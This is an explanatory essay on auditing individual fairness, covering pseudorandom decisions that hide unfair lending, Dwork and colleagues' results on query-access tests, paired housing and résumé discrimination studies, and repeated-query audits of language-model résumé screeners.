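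Both lenders always give the same answer to a repeated query, so repeating one can show that the answer for a profile is now fixed, but not whether it was fixed before the first application. If two similar profiles have received opposite answers, later applicants with one profile are certain to be approved and those with the other are certain to be refused, whichever lender it is. But when profiles rarely repeat, nearly every applicant is the first with their profile, and the auditor can't tell whether those applicants had any chance of a different decision.

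An auditor with unlimited computing power could almost always tell the lender with the key from one that tosses coins, by trying every key. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the auditor has decisions on 200 different profiles. The lender with the key can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings of decisions, while coin tosses make all of them equally likely. The chance that coin tosses produce a string that matches some key is therefore at most 2⁻⁷², and the total variation distance between the distributions of the two data sets is almost 1. At a trillion keys per second, however, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years.

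The argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. The assumption is standard in cryptography. If computers get faster, the lender can use a longer key.

The same trick works for policies with other approval rates if the lender uses a pseudorandom function to compute the hashed thresholds from the previous section. An auditor with enough answers might be able to work out a hash function that is only pairwise independent. A pseudorandom function also protects the lender against an auditor who looks at many profiles together.

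If a rule required the lender to make a fresh draw for every submission, an auditor could detect the lender with the key by submitting the same application twenty times. That lender would still give the same answer every time, while twenty fresh tosses of a fair coin all agree only about once in 500,000 times.

The auditor could also expose the lender by using the key to compute decisions for similar profiles and find a pair with opposite answers before either person had applied. An auditor who read the program without the key would learn that a key determines the decisions, but not which profiles the lender refuses.

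### How demanding tests become when they can ask questions

Dwork and colleagues also compared the levels of access by asking how large a program must be to pass all the tests. If only enormous programs can pass, any program small enough to run in practice will fail some test.

They show how to build a program that passes. The builder starts with a prediction of 0.5 for everyone. If some test has an advantage above ε, the builder adjusts the predictions to reduce it, then looks for another such test. In the example with patients under and over 60, the test for survivors under 60 outputs 1 for 40% of the real files and 25% of the simulated ones. The builder then adds half of this difference, 0.075, to the prediction for everyone under 60.

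Each adjustment lowers the mean squared error between the predictions and the patients' true chances by at least 3ε²/4. This error starts at no more than 1/4, because the first prediction is within 0.5 of every patient's true chance. There can therefore be at most 1/(3ε²) adjustments, which means no more than 33 when ε = 0.1.

The finished program contains copies of the tests that led to the adjustments. If each test has s logic gates and no more than sample access, each adjustment adds at most about 3s gates, so the program has at most about 100s gates for ε = 0.1. With oracle access, the program must also compute the answers to each test's queries. Each copy of a test then includes q copies of the current program, where q is the number of queries, and every adjustment multiplies the program's size by about 2q + 1. With ten queries and 33 adjustments, the bound exceeds 10⁴³ times s.

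| What a test can learn about the program | Size of a program that is sure to pass |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or predictions for the sampled people | of order s/ε² |
| Predictions for any q profiles it chooses | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| The program's code | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

In the table, O(1/ε²) means at most some constant times 1/ε². The last row covers tests whose running time can grow as a fixed power of the code's length.

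These figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that large programs are necessary. To show that such programs are needed, Dwork and colleagues constructed a case based on counting k-cliques, which are groups of k points in a network that are all connected to one another. The best known methods for counting k-cliques among n points take time that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

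In this case, each "patient" is a network together with a number j, and the outcome is a yes or no computed from the number of j-cliques. A test with oracle access can check the outcome without doing the hard counting. For each point in the network, it queries the program about the (j−1)-cliques among that point's neighbours. It then adds the answers and divides by j, because each j-clique is counted once for each of its j points. For example, in a network of four points that are all connected, each point has three neighbours with three links between them. The sum is 12, and dividing by 3 gives the correct number of triangles, 4.

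Small cliques are easy to count, so a test can check the program's counts of them directly. Once the program must count these correctly, the next test can use its answers to check its counts of slightly larger cliques, and so on up to k. The tests also correct occasional wrong answers. A program that passes every test must be able to count k-cliques, even though each test takes only about n³ time. If counting k-cliques takes time n^(αk) for some constant α, no program much faster than this can pass with ε = 1/(100k). Under sample access, by contrast, a program of order s/ε² always suffices.

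The evidence that counting cliques is this hard has weakened. In 2020, Dwork and colleagues could point out that a much faster method would refute the counting version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that also counts solutions. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the consequences of the hypothesis may still be true. The algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't by itself break pseudorandom functions. But *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted a related assumption about a more general kind of clique.

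The theorem turns any lower bound on counting cliques into a lower bound on programs that pass. Oracle access would therefore still be more demanding if the exponent of n grew more slowly with k, as long as it kept growing. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses a weaker assumption close to this one, that no deterministic algorithm can detect k-cliques in time F(k)·n^c with the same c for every k. For the theorem, the assumption would also need to rule out randomized algorithms.

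A second version of the theorem doesn't depend on cliques. It assumes only that some problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory has no fast randomized solution. However, no fast program could compute nature's outcomes in this version, so this version could hardly describe a lender, who has to compute a decision for every applicant.

### The case for query access

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the programs they audit. They argue that an auditor who can query a program can run much stronger tests than one with the same computing power who sees only the predictions for people in the records.

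Dwork and colleagues proved that an auditor gains little by questioning the program in advance, keeping a short summary, and then testing a case using only that summary and the prediction for that case. This is because a sample-access test could have the same summary built in. The extra power comes from choosing questions after seeing the case. A regulator who wants this benefit should therefore let auditors ask about people similar to a particular applicant, not just give them predictions for a list agreed beforehand.

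The theorem is a weak basis for a general policy, though. It shows that queries can make a large difference, but in its example people's profiles are networks and their outcomes depend on cliques. The proof doesn't show that credit records are like this. The theorem is also about whether predictions match outcomes, and a lender could make predictions that match outcomes while treating similar people very differently.

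Individual fairness gives a simpler argument for the same access. An auditor who can read the probabilities can expose a violation by subtracting the probabilities for two similar profiles. If the lender with the secret key answered honestly, it would have to report a probability of 0 or 1 for each profile, and the auditor would soon find two similar profiles with opposite answers.

However, the queries in the theorem return probabilities, and a lender might agree to return only decisions. This would probably matter little in the clique example, where a program that passes must give probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most profiles, so a single decision would usually show which. It would matter much more if the probabilities were near 1/2. The auditor would then need many independent decisions on the same profile, and couldn't get them from a lender that always repeats its first answer.

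## Paired tests of landlords and employers

An auditor who can't find similar applicants in the records can sometimes invent them. Fair housing groups in the United States have sent pairs of trained testers to the same landlord since the 1960s, and economists send employers made-up résumés. The two applicants in a pair are alike in everything that should matter but differ in race or sex. The auditor takes the distance between them to be 0, so individual fairness requires the landlord or employer to give both exactly the same chance of a favourable response. The auditor still gets only one response from each visit or application.

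### Two visitors to the same landlord

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has paid for a national study of this kind about once a decade since the late 1970s. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports the fourth. According to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), the fourth study consisted of 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Testers posed as renters in 4,838 of the tests and as homebuyers in the rest. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same gender and similar age contacted the same agent about a randomly chosen advertisement. Both presented themselves as clearly able to afford the home, and each separately recorded what the agent told and showed them.

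*Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (Turner, Ross and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure of the previous study, from 2000, in more detail. The researchers gave both partners comparable incomes, debts, jobs and families, and decided at random who would visit first. Partners never discussed their visits with each other. About a tenth of the testers also had to write a full account of the visit. Testers learned only afterwards whether they had to write one, which discouraged them from making visits up. No tester submitted a formal application, so the studies cover only the early steps of finding a home.

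No two people are exactly alike, so a distance of 0 between paired testers is an assumption. The National Academies' *Defining Housing Discrimination* points out that nobody can assign race to a tester at random. If the white testers in one city happened to be more charming, the effect of their charm would look like an effect of race. HUD adds that testers usually know what the study is for and may behave differently because they expect discrimination. An agent may also fail to notice a tester's race. In the 2012 study, agents showed fewer homes to minority renters whom independent coders could easily identify as minorities than to minority renters whom the coders took to be white.

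### The gross and net measures

The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent treated the white tester better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent treated the minority tester better. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) gives these figures for several kinds of treatment. The table shows how often agents told one tester about more available homes than the other, in tests where both met an agent.

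| Minority testers | Same number for both | More for the white tester (gross) | More for the minority tester | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 54.1% | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 |
| Hispanic renters | 54.7% | 29.1% | 16.2% | 12.8 |
| Asian renters | 54.9% | 27.0% | 18.1% | 8.8 |
| Black homebuyers | 21.2% | 46.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 |
| Hispanic homebuyers | 22.4% | 39.9% | 37.7% | 2.3 |
| Asian homebuyers | 20.9% | 44.1% | 35.0% | 9.2 |

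Some rows don't subtract exactly because of rounding. The net figures for Hispanic and Asian homebuyers could be due to chance, while the other four are statistically significant. Outright refusals were rare. In 95% of the tests with Black renters, agents either told both testers about at least one available home or told neither, and the net difference was only 0.9 points.

Chance inflates the gross measure because even a fair agent often treats two visitors differently. Someone may rent the flat between the two visits, or the agent may forget to mention it. Suppose every agent mentions a flat to each visitor independently with probability 1/2, regardless of race. Agents would then favour the white tester in 25% of tests and the minority tester in another 25%, even though both testers have the same chance of hearing about the flat. A gross measure above 0 is therefore no evidence of discrimination.

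The net measure removes this effect. If an agent gives a favourable response to white testers with probability p and to minority testers with probability q, and the two responses are independent, the agent favours the white tester with probability p(1 − q) and the minority tester with probability q(1 − p). The difference is

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

The net measure thus estimates the average gap between the two probabilities over all agents, much like the difference between a lender's two branches. This holds even if the responses are not independent. For example, an agent who mentions a flat only to the first visitor of the day always treats the two testers differently, but because the order of visits is random, each group benefits equally often.

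Neither measure gives the share of agents who discriminate. If every agent had p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, all of them would discriminate, but the gross measure would be 36% and the net measure 20%. The net measure does give a minimum for the share who discriminate, because no agent's gap between p and q can exceed 1. Setting aside sampling error and any differences between the testers other than race, at least about 9% of agents in the tests for Black renters must have favoured white testers.

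This minimum can be far too low, because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as they could between the lender's two branches. If half of all agents helped only white testers and the other half only minority testers, the net measure would be 0. Turner and colleagues give reasons why agents might favour minority testers. A minority landlord might prefer tenants of the same background, an agent might think minority customers need extra help, and an agent who steers customers by race might keep white buyers away from homes in minority neighbourhoods.

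Pitingolo and Ross nevertheless consider the net measure reasonable, because they think most of the tests favouring minority testers are due to chance. Agents steered Black and Asian homebuyers away from whiter neighbourhoods, but the net differences were only 5.0 and 5.9 points, far smaller than the shares of tests in which one buyer heard about more homes than the other. However, these steering figures are also net measures, so steering in opposite directions would cancel out in them.

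### Two testers of the same race

Another way to find out how much of a difference in treatment is due to chance is to send two testers of the same race to the same agent. The 2000 study included tests of this kind in Baltimore and Miami in 2001, with 65 to 73 three-person tests for each city and type of housing. In half of the tests, two minority testers followed a white tester, and in the other half, two white testers followed a minority tester. Investigators building a legal case usually send the minority tester between two white ones, but that leaves more time between the two white visits, so more can change by chance.

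If the agents who favoured minority testers did so systematically, they would do it more often than they favoured one particular tester over another of the same race, whereas chance alone should make the two shares similar. In Baltimore, agents told the Black renter about more homes than the white renter in 30.4% of tests. When both testers were of the same race, agents told one particular tester about more homes than the other in 30.4% of tests as well.

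Turner and colleagues made 80 such comparisons, ranging from security deposits to help with mortgages. Six showed a statistically significant difference, four at the 5% level and two only at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about eight differences significant at the 10% level, including about four at the 5% level. They concluded that they had no convincing evidence of systematic treatment in favour of minority testers.

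Only one of the six differences pointed to such treatment. Baltimore agents invited the Black renter but not the white renter to fill in an application in 29.0% of tests, compared with 8.7% for two testers of the same race. For the other five differences, agents treated testers of the same race differently more often than they favoured the minority tester. In Miami, for example, agents told the Hispanic buyer but not the white buyer that they qualified for a home in 6.2% of tests, compared with 32.3% for two testers of the same race.

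An earlier volume of the study, also titled *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, suggested an explanation for similar preliminary results. Agents who worry about fair housing law may take more care to be consistent when two customers of different races arrive close together.

Independent draws would also produce some of this difference. If an agent gives a favourable response with probability 0.6 to white testers and 0.4 to minority testers, it favours the minority tester with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but favours a given one of two same-race testers with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A researcher who subtracted 0.24 from the gross measure of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 would get 0.12, although the true gap is 0.20. Same-race visits are useful for detecting hidden favouritism, but subtracting their rate from the gross measure understates the gap.

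There were also so few tests that a sizeable difference in treatment could arise by chance. Suppose that in 70 tests agents favoured the minority tester 14 times and the chosen same-race tester 7 times. The difference would be ten percentage points, but if agents were equally likely to favour either tester, those 21 tests would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, almost one time in five.

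### A model of employers

Researchers can send more applications to an employer than testers to a landlord, because a résumé costs much less than a visit. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) uses data from three earlier résumé experiments to study individual job openings. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent two résumés with distinctively white names and two with distinctively Black names to each of 1,112 openings in Boston and Chicago. John Nunley and colleagues sent four résumés with a random mix of names to each of 2,305 openings for recent graduates. Eva Arceo-Gomez and Raymundo Campos-Vasquez sent eight résumés, four from women and four from men, to each of 802 openings in Mexico City.

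In Kline and Walters's model, each job calls back white applicants with probability p and Black applicants with probability q, and each callback is an independent draw. The job discriminates if p and q differ, even if every applicant so far has received the same response. Since the résumés also vary in other randomly assigned details, p and q are averages over those details. If the averages differ, some pair of résumés that are identical except for race must have different chances of a callback, which violates individual fairness. Equal averages don't rule out violations, because differences in opposite directions could cancel out.

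Researchers want to know how the callback probabilities, p for white applicants and q for Black applicants, vary from job to job. As with the coins in Tian and colleagues' work, researchers can learn only certain averages over all jobs, called moments, from a few draws per job. The chance that a job calls back two particular white applicants and one particular Black applicant is p²q, so the share of jobs that do this estimates the average of p²q. In general, sending m white and n Black applications to each job identifies the average of every product pⁱqʲ where i is at most m and j is at most n.

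| Applications per job | Highest powers identified | What this shows about the gap p − q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 white, 1 Black | p and q | Its average |
| 2 white, 2 Black | p² and q² | How much it varies between jobs |
| 3 white, 3 Black | p³ and q³ | Whether a few jobs have much larger gaps in one direction |
| 4 white, 4 Black | p⁴ and q⁴ | How common very large gaps are in either direction |

Nunley and colleagues could learn something about third powers from only four applications per job, because some jobs received three white applicants and one Black applicant, and others received three Black applicants and one white applicant.

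### Why the second application matters

In a hypothetical population A, every employer calls back each applicant with probability 1/2. In population B, a quarter of employers call back everyone, a quarter call back no one, a quarter call back only white applicants and a quarter call back only Black applicants. No employer in A discriminates, but half of those in B violate individual fairness as severely as possible.

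If each employer receives one white and one Black application, there are four possible outcomes: the employer calls both applicants, neither, only the white applicant or only the Black applicant. Each outcome has probability 1/4 in both populations, so the gross measure is 25% and the net measure is 0 in both. Even data from a million employers would not distinguish the two populations. This is the same problem as with the lender's coin and table.

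With two applications per group, an employer in A calls both white applicants and neither Black applicant with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. In B the probability is 1/4, because a quarter of employers always do this. The researchers could also look for employers who call exactly one of the two applicants from the same group. No employer in B does this, but an employer in A does it for at least one group with probability 3/4. The chance that ten employers in A would all treat both members of each group alike is about one in a million.

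A single number captures the difference. The average squared gap, the average of (p − q)², is 0 only if practically no employer discriminates, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel in it. Since (p − q)² = p² + q² − 2pq, researchers can estimate it as

the share of jobs that call both white applicants
+ the share that call both Black applicants
− 2 × the chance that a job calls a given white and a given Black applicant.

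In A this is 1/4 + 1/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 0, and in B it is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2.

For the Boston and Chicago experiment, Kline and Walters estimated an average gap of 3.1 percentage points in favour of white applicants, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points between jobs. They describe a market in which discrimination is slight in most jobs and heavy in a few. Their estimates give an average squared gap of about 0.0077, so if they are exact, no more than about 19% of jobs can have a gap above 20 points. This limit applies to the jobs as a group and doesn't show whether any particular job has a large gap.

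### From all employers to one

Four responses alone can't show whether an employer discriminates. An employer who called both white applicants and neither Black applicant would certainly be discriminating in population B, but certainly not in population A. A fair employer can produce this pattern with probability 1/16, so even a test that flagged only this most extreme pattern would have a false-alarm rate above 5%. Kline and Walters therefore combine the direct evidence from one job with indirect evidence from all the others.

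Among jobs for which the employer called exactly two of the four applicants, an employer that doesn't discriminate is equally likely to have called any of the six possible pairs, whatever the job's callback probability. It therefore calls the two white applicants with probability 1/6, the two Black applicants with probability 1/6 and one of each with probability 4/6.

Now suppose that, for 100 such jobs, employers called both white applicants for 50, both Black applicants for 10 and one of each for 40. (These numbers are invented and ignore sampling error.) Employers that don't discriminate call one of each two thirds of the time, so 60 jobs without discrimination would produce all 40 mixed results. At most 60 of the jobs can therefore be free of discrimination, and employers must have discriminated in at least 40. Those 60 would account for only 10 of the 50 jobs where employers called both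 white applicants, so employers discriminated in at least 40 of those 50, or 80%.

Kline and Walters obtained tighter bounds by using every possible number of callbacks at once. They used a computer to find the population of jobs with the smallest share of discriminating jobs among all those that could have produced the estimated callback rates.

| Experiment | Callback rates | Minimum share of jobs that discriminate |
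|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.4% white, 6.3% Black | 13% against Black applicants |
| Nunley and colleagues | 18.0% white, 15.4% Black | 17% against Black applicants |
| Arceo-Gomez and Campos-Vasquez | 13.8% women, 10.8% men | 19% against men, 9% against women |

In Mexico City, there was discrimination in both directions, which a net measure such as the average difference of three points could not have revealed. In Nunley and colleagues' experiment, the minimum rises to 36% if it includes jobs that favour Black applicants, but the evidence for those jobs was weak and could be due to chance.

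In the same experiment, Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85% of the jobs that called both white applicants and neither Black applicant discriminate against Black applicants. In the Boston and Chicago data, their method also implied that at least 21% of the jobs that called all four applicants discriminate, even though those employers treated everyone in the sample alike. An employer in that group might fairly object that the evidence against it comes entirely from other employers.

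The figure of at least 85% is less certain than it sounds, because it treats the estimated callback rates as exact. Kline and Walters also fitted the same experiment with a simpler model, in which some jobs don't discriminate and the rest all discriminate to the same degree. This model also put the share of all jobs that discriminate at about 17%, but it put the share among jobs with the suspicious pattern at only 62%. It matches the estimated callback rates only approximately, though a rough test did not reject its fit. An employer with this pattern is much more likely than average to discriminate, but whether the chance is 62% or at least 85% depends on the method.

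### How many discriminators an audit would catch

Kline and Walters used the simpler model to work out how well a regulator could detect discrimination. They assumed that the regulator knows how callback probabilities vary between jobs, perhaps from an earlier experiment, and investigates a job only if the employer is at least 80% likely to be discriminating. With two white and two Black applications per job, the regulator would investigate almost none of the jobs, whether or not the employer discriminates.

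By sending each job five résumés with Black names and five with white names, the regulator would catch about 7.5% of the jobs that discriminate and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others. Giving the Black names strong résumés and the white names weak ones would raise the share caught to about 10%, because an employer who still prefers the white applicants gives stronger evidence of discrimination. The share wrongly investigated would stay below 0.2%.

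Suppose the regulator tests 10,000 jobs, 1,700 of which discriminate. Sending ten ordinary applications to each job would lead to about 128 correct investigations and no more than 17 mistaken ones, but over 1,570 of the discriminating jobs would pass. About 16% of the jobs that passed would be discriminating ones, compared with 17% of all the jobs tested. The audit can therefore give good grounds for investigating a few employers, but passing it is very weak evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate.

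A conventional significance test would do worse. With four applications per job, a test that limited false alarms to 1% of innocent jobs would lead to more investigations, but most would be mistaken because innocent jobs far outnumber guilty ones. Kline and Walters also considered a cautious regulator who knows only the moments of the distribution and prepares for the worst population consistent with them. That regulator would investigate only slightly fewer jobs than one who knew the whole distribution.

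### Are callbacks independent?

These results all assume that callbacks at the same job are independent draws. That assumption fails if an employer stops reading after finding one good candidate or notices that several résumés look alike.

Kline and Walters tested whether an applicant's chances depended on the other three applications to the same job. They could do this because Nunley and colleagues had assigned race and other characteristics independently to each résumé. Changing the racial mix of the other applicants had no significant effect. Only one of the 12 characteristics they examined had a significant effect, and a joint test of all 12 was not significant (p = 0.45).

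The second test used the order in which the Mexico City employers received their applications. If the draws are independent, every sequence with the same number of callbacks is equally likely. An employer who stopped early would call back some of the first applicants and none of the last. The sequences were consistent with independence (p = 0.53), and the first four applicants were not called back significantly more often than the last four (p = 0.12).

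Draws shared within a group, like the single coin for the lender's two branches, would pass both tests. If every employer tossed one coin for all white applicants and another for all Black applicants, the results would look exactly like population B, although everyone had a 1/2 chance before the tosses. Whether that counts as discrimination again depends on whether one judges the lottery or its result. A hiring manager's mood or a chance remark from a colleague could have an effect similar to these coin tosses.

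The tests also apply only to small numbers of applications. Kline and Walters expect the assumption to fail if researchers send many more than eight applications to one job, and hundreds would overwhelm the employer. The auditor therefore can't estimate a single job's probabilities by sending more and more résumés.

### What pooling assumes

Kline and Walters also assume that the jobs are random draws from one population. The probability they assign to a job describes all the jobs in that population with the same callback pattern, so it depends on which jobs the auditor groups together.

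Suppose that each employer receives applications from two white and two Black applicants. Employers who discriminate always call white applicants and never call Black applicants, while all others call each applicant with probability 1/2. If 17.5% of employers discriminate, then 77% of those who call both white applicants and neither Black applicant are discriminating. Now suppose that the 17.5% is an average across two industries of equal size, with 30% of employers discriminating in one and 5% in the other. Among employers with this pattern of calls, 87% discriminate in the first industry and 46% in the second, but an auditor who pooled the industries would report 77% for both.

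Smaller groups would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer jobs from which to estimate how common discrimination is. An employer could always argue for a narrower group, and a group with only one job would provide no indirect evidence. A reasonable grouping may be good enough for a regulator choosing whom to investigate, but the resulting evidence is much weaker as proof against one employer, because it rests partly on what other employers did. Turner and colleagues similarly wrote that they had not designed their housing tests to gather evidence against particular agents, and that decisions to prosecute require case-by-case judgement.

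### Testing whole companies

An auditor can collect more direct evidence by treating a large company, rather than a single job opening, as the decision-maker. The auditor can then send applications to many of the company's openings without overwhelming any of them. Kline, Evan Rose and Walters did this in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, while limiting the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one of the 23. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), they graded and named 97 of the employers.

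A company's result is also an average, taken over its job openings, so opposite gaps at different openings can cancel. A large gap shows that applicants with Black names had lower chances at the company as a whole, but not which openings caused the gap.

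## A language model that screens applicants and can be asked again

An employer would notice hundreds of copies of the same application, but a language model can process each copy without any record of the others. If the model draws its answers at random, an auditor can estimate its probability of shortlisting a particular résumé by submitting that résumé many times and counting how often it is shortlisted.

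### How sampling produces a decision

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this step as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called temperature. If an employer asks the model to answer only "yes" or "no" to shortlisting an applicant, π(x) is the probability of "yes", and each call produces a new realised decision. If the model writes out its reasoning first, π(x) is the probability of "yes" averaged over all the reasoning it might have written.

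The model divides its scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. For a one-word answer, this raises the odds of a yes to the power of one over the temperature. A résumé with a 0.6 chance of a yes at temperature 1 has odds of 1.5. At temperature 0.5, the odds are 1.5², or 2.25, and the chance is 0.69. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely word.

Lowering the temperature therefore makes decisions more consistent for each applicant, but it can also widen the gap between applicants. Here are two nearly identical résumés on either side of an even chance:

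| Temperature | First résumé | Second résumé | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In practice, answers can vary even at temperature 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that online services process many users' requests in batches, and that the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding errors, which can change the answer. At temperatures above 0, such errors also shift the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where borderline applicants would be.

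### Scoring the same CV seven times

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured how much a model's decisions vary when nothing about the applicant changes. They had four models assess each of 572 real CVs, from 11 occupations, seven times against a job description. The models answered questions about skills, experience and so on, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. An applicant who scored 50 or more counted as a fit. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, write text, while the other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models" that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers.

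| Model | Typical spread of one CV's score | Labels that differ from the CV's most common label | Top-five CVs missing from the top five in a given run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 5.6% understates how often two runs disagree. If one of a CV's seven labels differs from the other six, that is 1/7 of its labels, but two runs picked at random disagree on that CV with probability 2/7. The possible splits imply that two runs of GPT-6 Luna disagree on between 7.5% and 11% of the CVs on average. Between 13% and 39% of the CVs got both labels across the seven runs.

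Ul Haq and colleagues then added one line to each CV giving a gender, ethnicity, region of origin or name. Depending on the line, 24.5% to 50.0% of GPT-6 Luna's top-five candidates dropped out of the top five, as did 3.7% to 14.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. These figures are less alarming beside the 29.6% and 18.3% that dropped out when the CVs were unchanged. The comparison is rough because a rerun rescores every CV in the pool, while Ul Haq and colleagues rescored only the altered CV and kept its competitors' scores fixed, which tends to produce fewer changes.

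They found no statistically significant effect on either GPT model's average scores, and they point out that this does not mean the models are unbiased. Since they scored each altered version only once, the difference between two versions of a CV has a random error of about 5.8 points for GPT-6 Luna. Averaging over 572 CVs reduces the error to about 0.24 points, so they would often miss an average effect of half a point. For any particular CV, they could not distinguish a gap of several points from noise.

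Laya gave the same answer every time, yet adding one line pushed 11.8% to 23.5% of its shortlisted candidates out of the top five. This happened even when the line said "Gender: Male" or gave a typically white name. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found that models for retrieving résumés can be as sensitive to non-demographic edits as to demographic ones. They suggested that the cause may be general brittleness. Brittleness is still a problem for individual fairness, which applies regardless of why two similar people got different chances. If a trivial edit leaves the distance at 0, any change it makes to the probability is a violation.

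### Three runs, and three more

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, found that how much decisions vary between runs depends on the screening procedure as well as the model. They used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to screen constructed résumés, including 191 borderline résumé-job matches, and ran each borderline decision three times. In one procedure, a single model call scored the match. In the other, an agent for the candidate and an agent for the employer exchanged messages before a fixed rule determined the decision.

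With GPT-5.5, the single call gave mixed decisions on 2 of the 191 matches, and the two agents did so on 28. With Opus 4.7, the counts were 5 and 21. Much of the difference came from the single call rejecting nearly everyone. When Gao and Jiang lowered its cutoff to pass about as many applicants as the two agents did, its mixed cases rose to 15 with GPT-5.5 and 14 with Opus 4.7.

They also reran the matches that had passed all three times. Under the two-agent procedure, 45 of 56 passed all three new runs, and under the single call with the lower cutoff, 60 of 71 did. Three identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a decision is certain, because an applicant with a 0.8 chance of passing each run will pass three in a row about half the time.

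### What one answer per résumé leaves open

Many audits compare matched résumés but collect only one answer for each. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with the same work history. GPT-4o-mini, playing a regular recruiter, gave the male versions $899 more on average. The difference varied between candidates with a standard deviation of about $3,000, so the average has a standard error of about $60 and is clearly above 0. But the model ran at temperature 0.5, and Keita and colleagues repeated identical prompts for only eight résumés. Their main data can't show how much of the variation between candidates came from the model treating them differently and how much came from random sampling of its answers.

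The paired versions also may not have been at distance 0, because they differed in more than names and pronouns. For example, the male version might describe a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, this wording raised GPT-4o-mini's estimates by about 1%, while a male name and pronouns had no statistically significant effect.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026; not the Gao and Jiang cited elsewhere) reports yes-or-no decisions from 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. GPT-3.5 answered yes for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points. Most of the newer models favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points.

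They set the temperature to 0 and treated the decisions as deterministic. If the decisions were deterministic, all 1,396 pairs are violations of the largest possible size, and the queries don't need to be repeated. If GPT-3.5's answers sometimes varied, some of the 443 pairs could be due to chance, along with a similar number of the 953. The net gap would still be evidence that the model favoured white names on average, as with the landlords, but we couldn't tell which pairs were real violations. Submitting the 1,396 pairs again would have helped to resolve this at little cost.

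The same problem affects reported flip rates. In *HALF* (2025), changing only the demographic cues in a résumé changed the decision 9.1% of the time for Claude 4 and 37% of the time for the much smaller LLaMA-1B. If Claude 4 were as variable as GPT-6 Luna, whose answers to an unchanged résumé disagree 7.5% to 11% of the time, its 9.1% flip rate would be no evidence of bias.

### How many repeats an auditor needs

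To compare two résumés, the auditor submits each one n times and compares the shares of yeses. If the true probabilities are p and q, the usual approximation for n is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the gap. When both probabilities are near 1/2, the expression in square brackets is about 0.5. A gap of 0.1 then takes 7.84 × 0.5/0.01 = 392 draws per résumé, and a gap of 0.05 takes four times as many, or 1,568. The same gap takes fewer draws when both probabilities are small. For example, probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 require about 137 per résumé.

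If the auditor tests 1,000 pairs and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the Bonferroni correction allows each test a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 4.06 and the required sample size from 392 to about 1,200. The table uses the prices that Ul Haq and colleagues reported, $0.79 per 1,000 calls for GPT-6 Luna and $9.65 per 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Test | Draws per résumé | Total calls | Cost with GPT-6 Luna | Cost with GPT-6.1 Sol |
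|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, gap of 0.1 | 392 | 784 | $0.62 | $7.57 |
| One pair, gap of 0.05 | 1,568 | 3,136 | $2.48 | $30.26 |
| 1,000 pairs, gap of 0.1 | 1,200 | 2.4 million | about $1,900 | about $23,200 |

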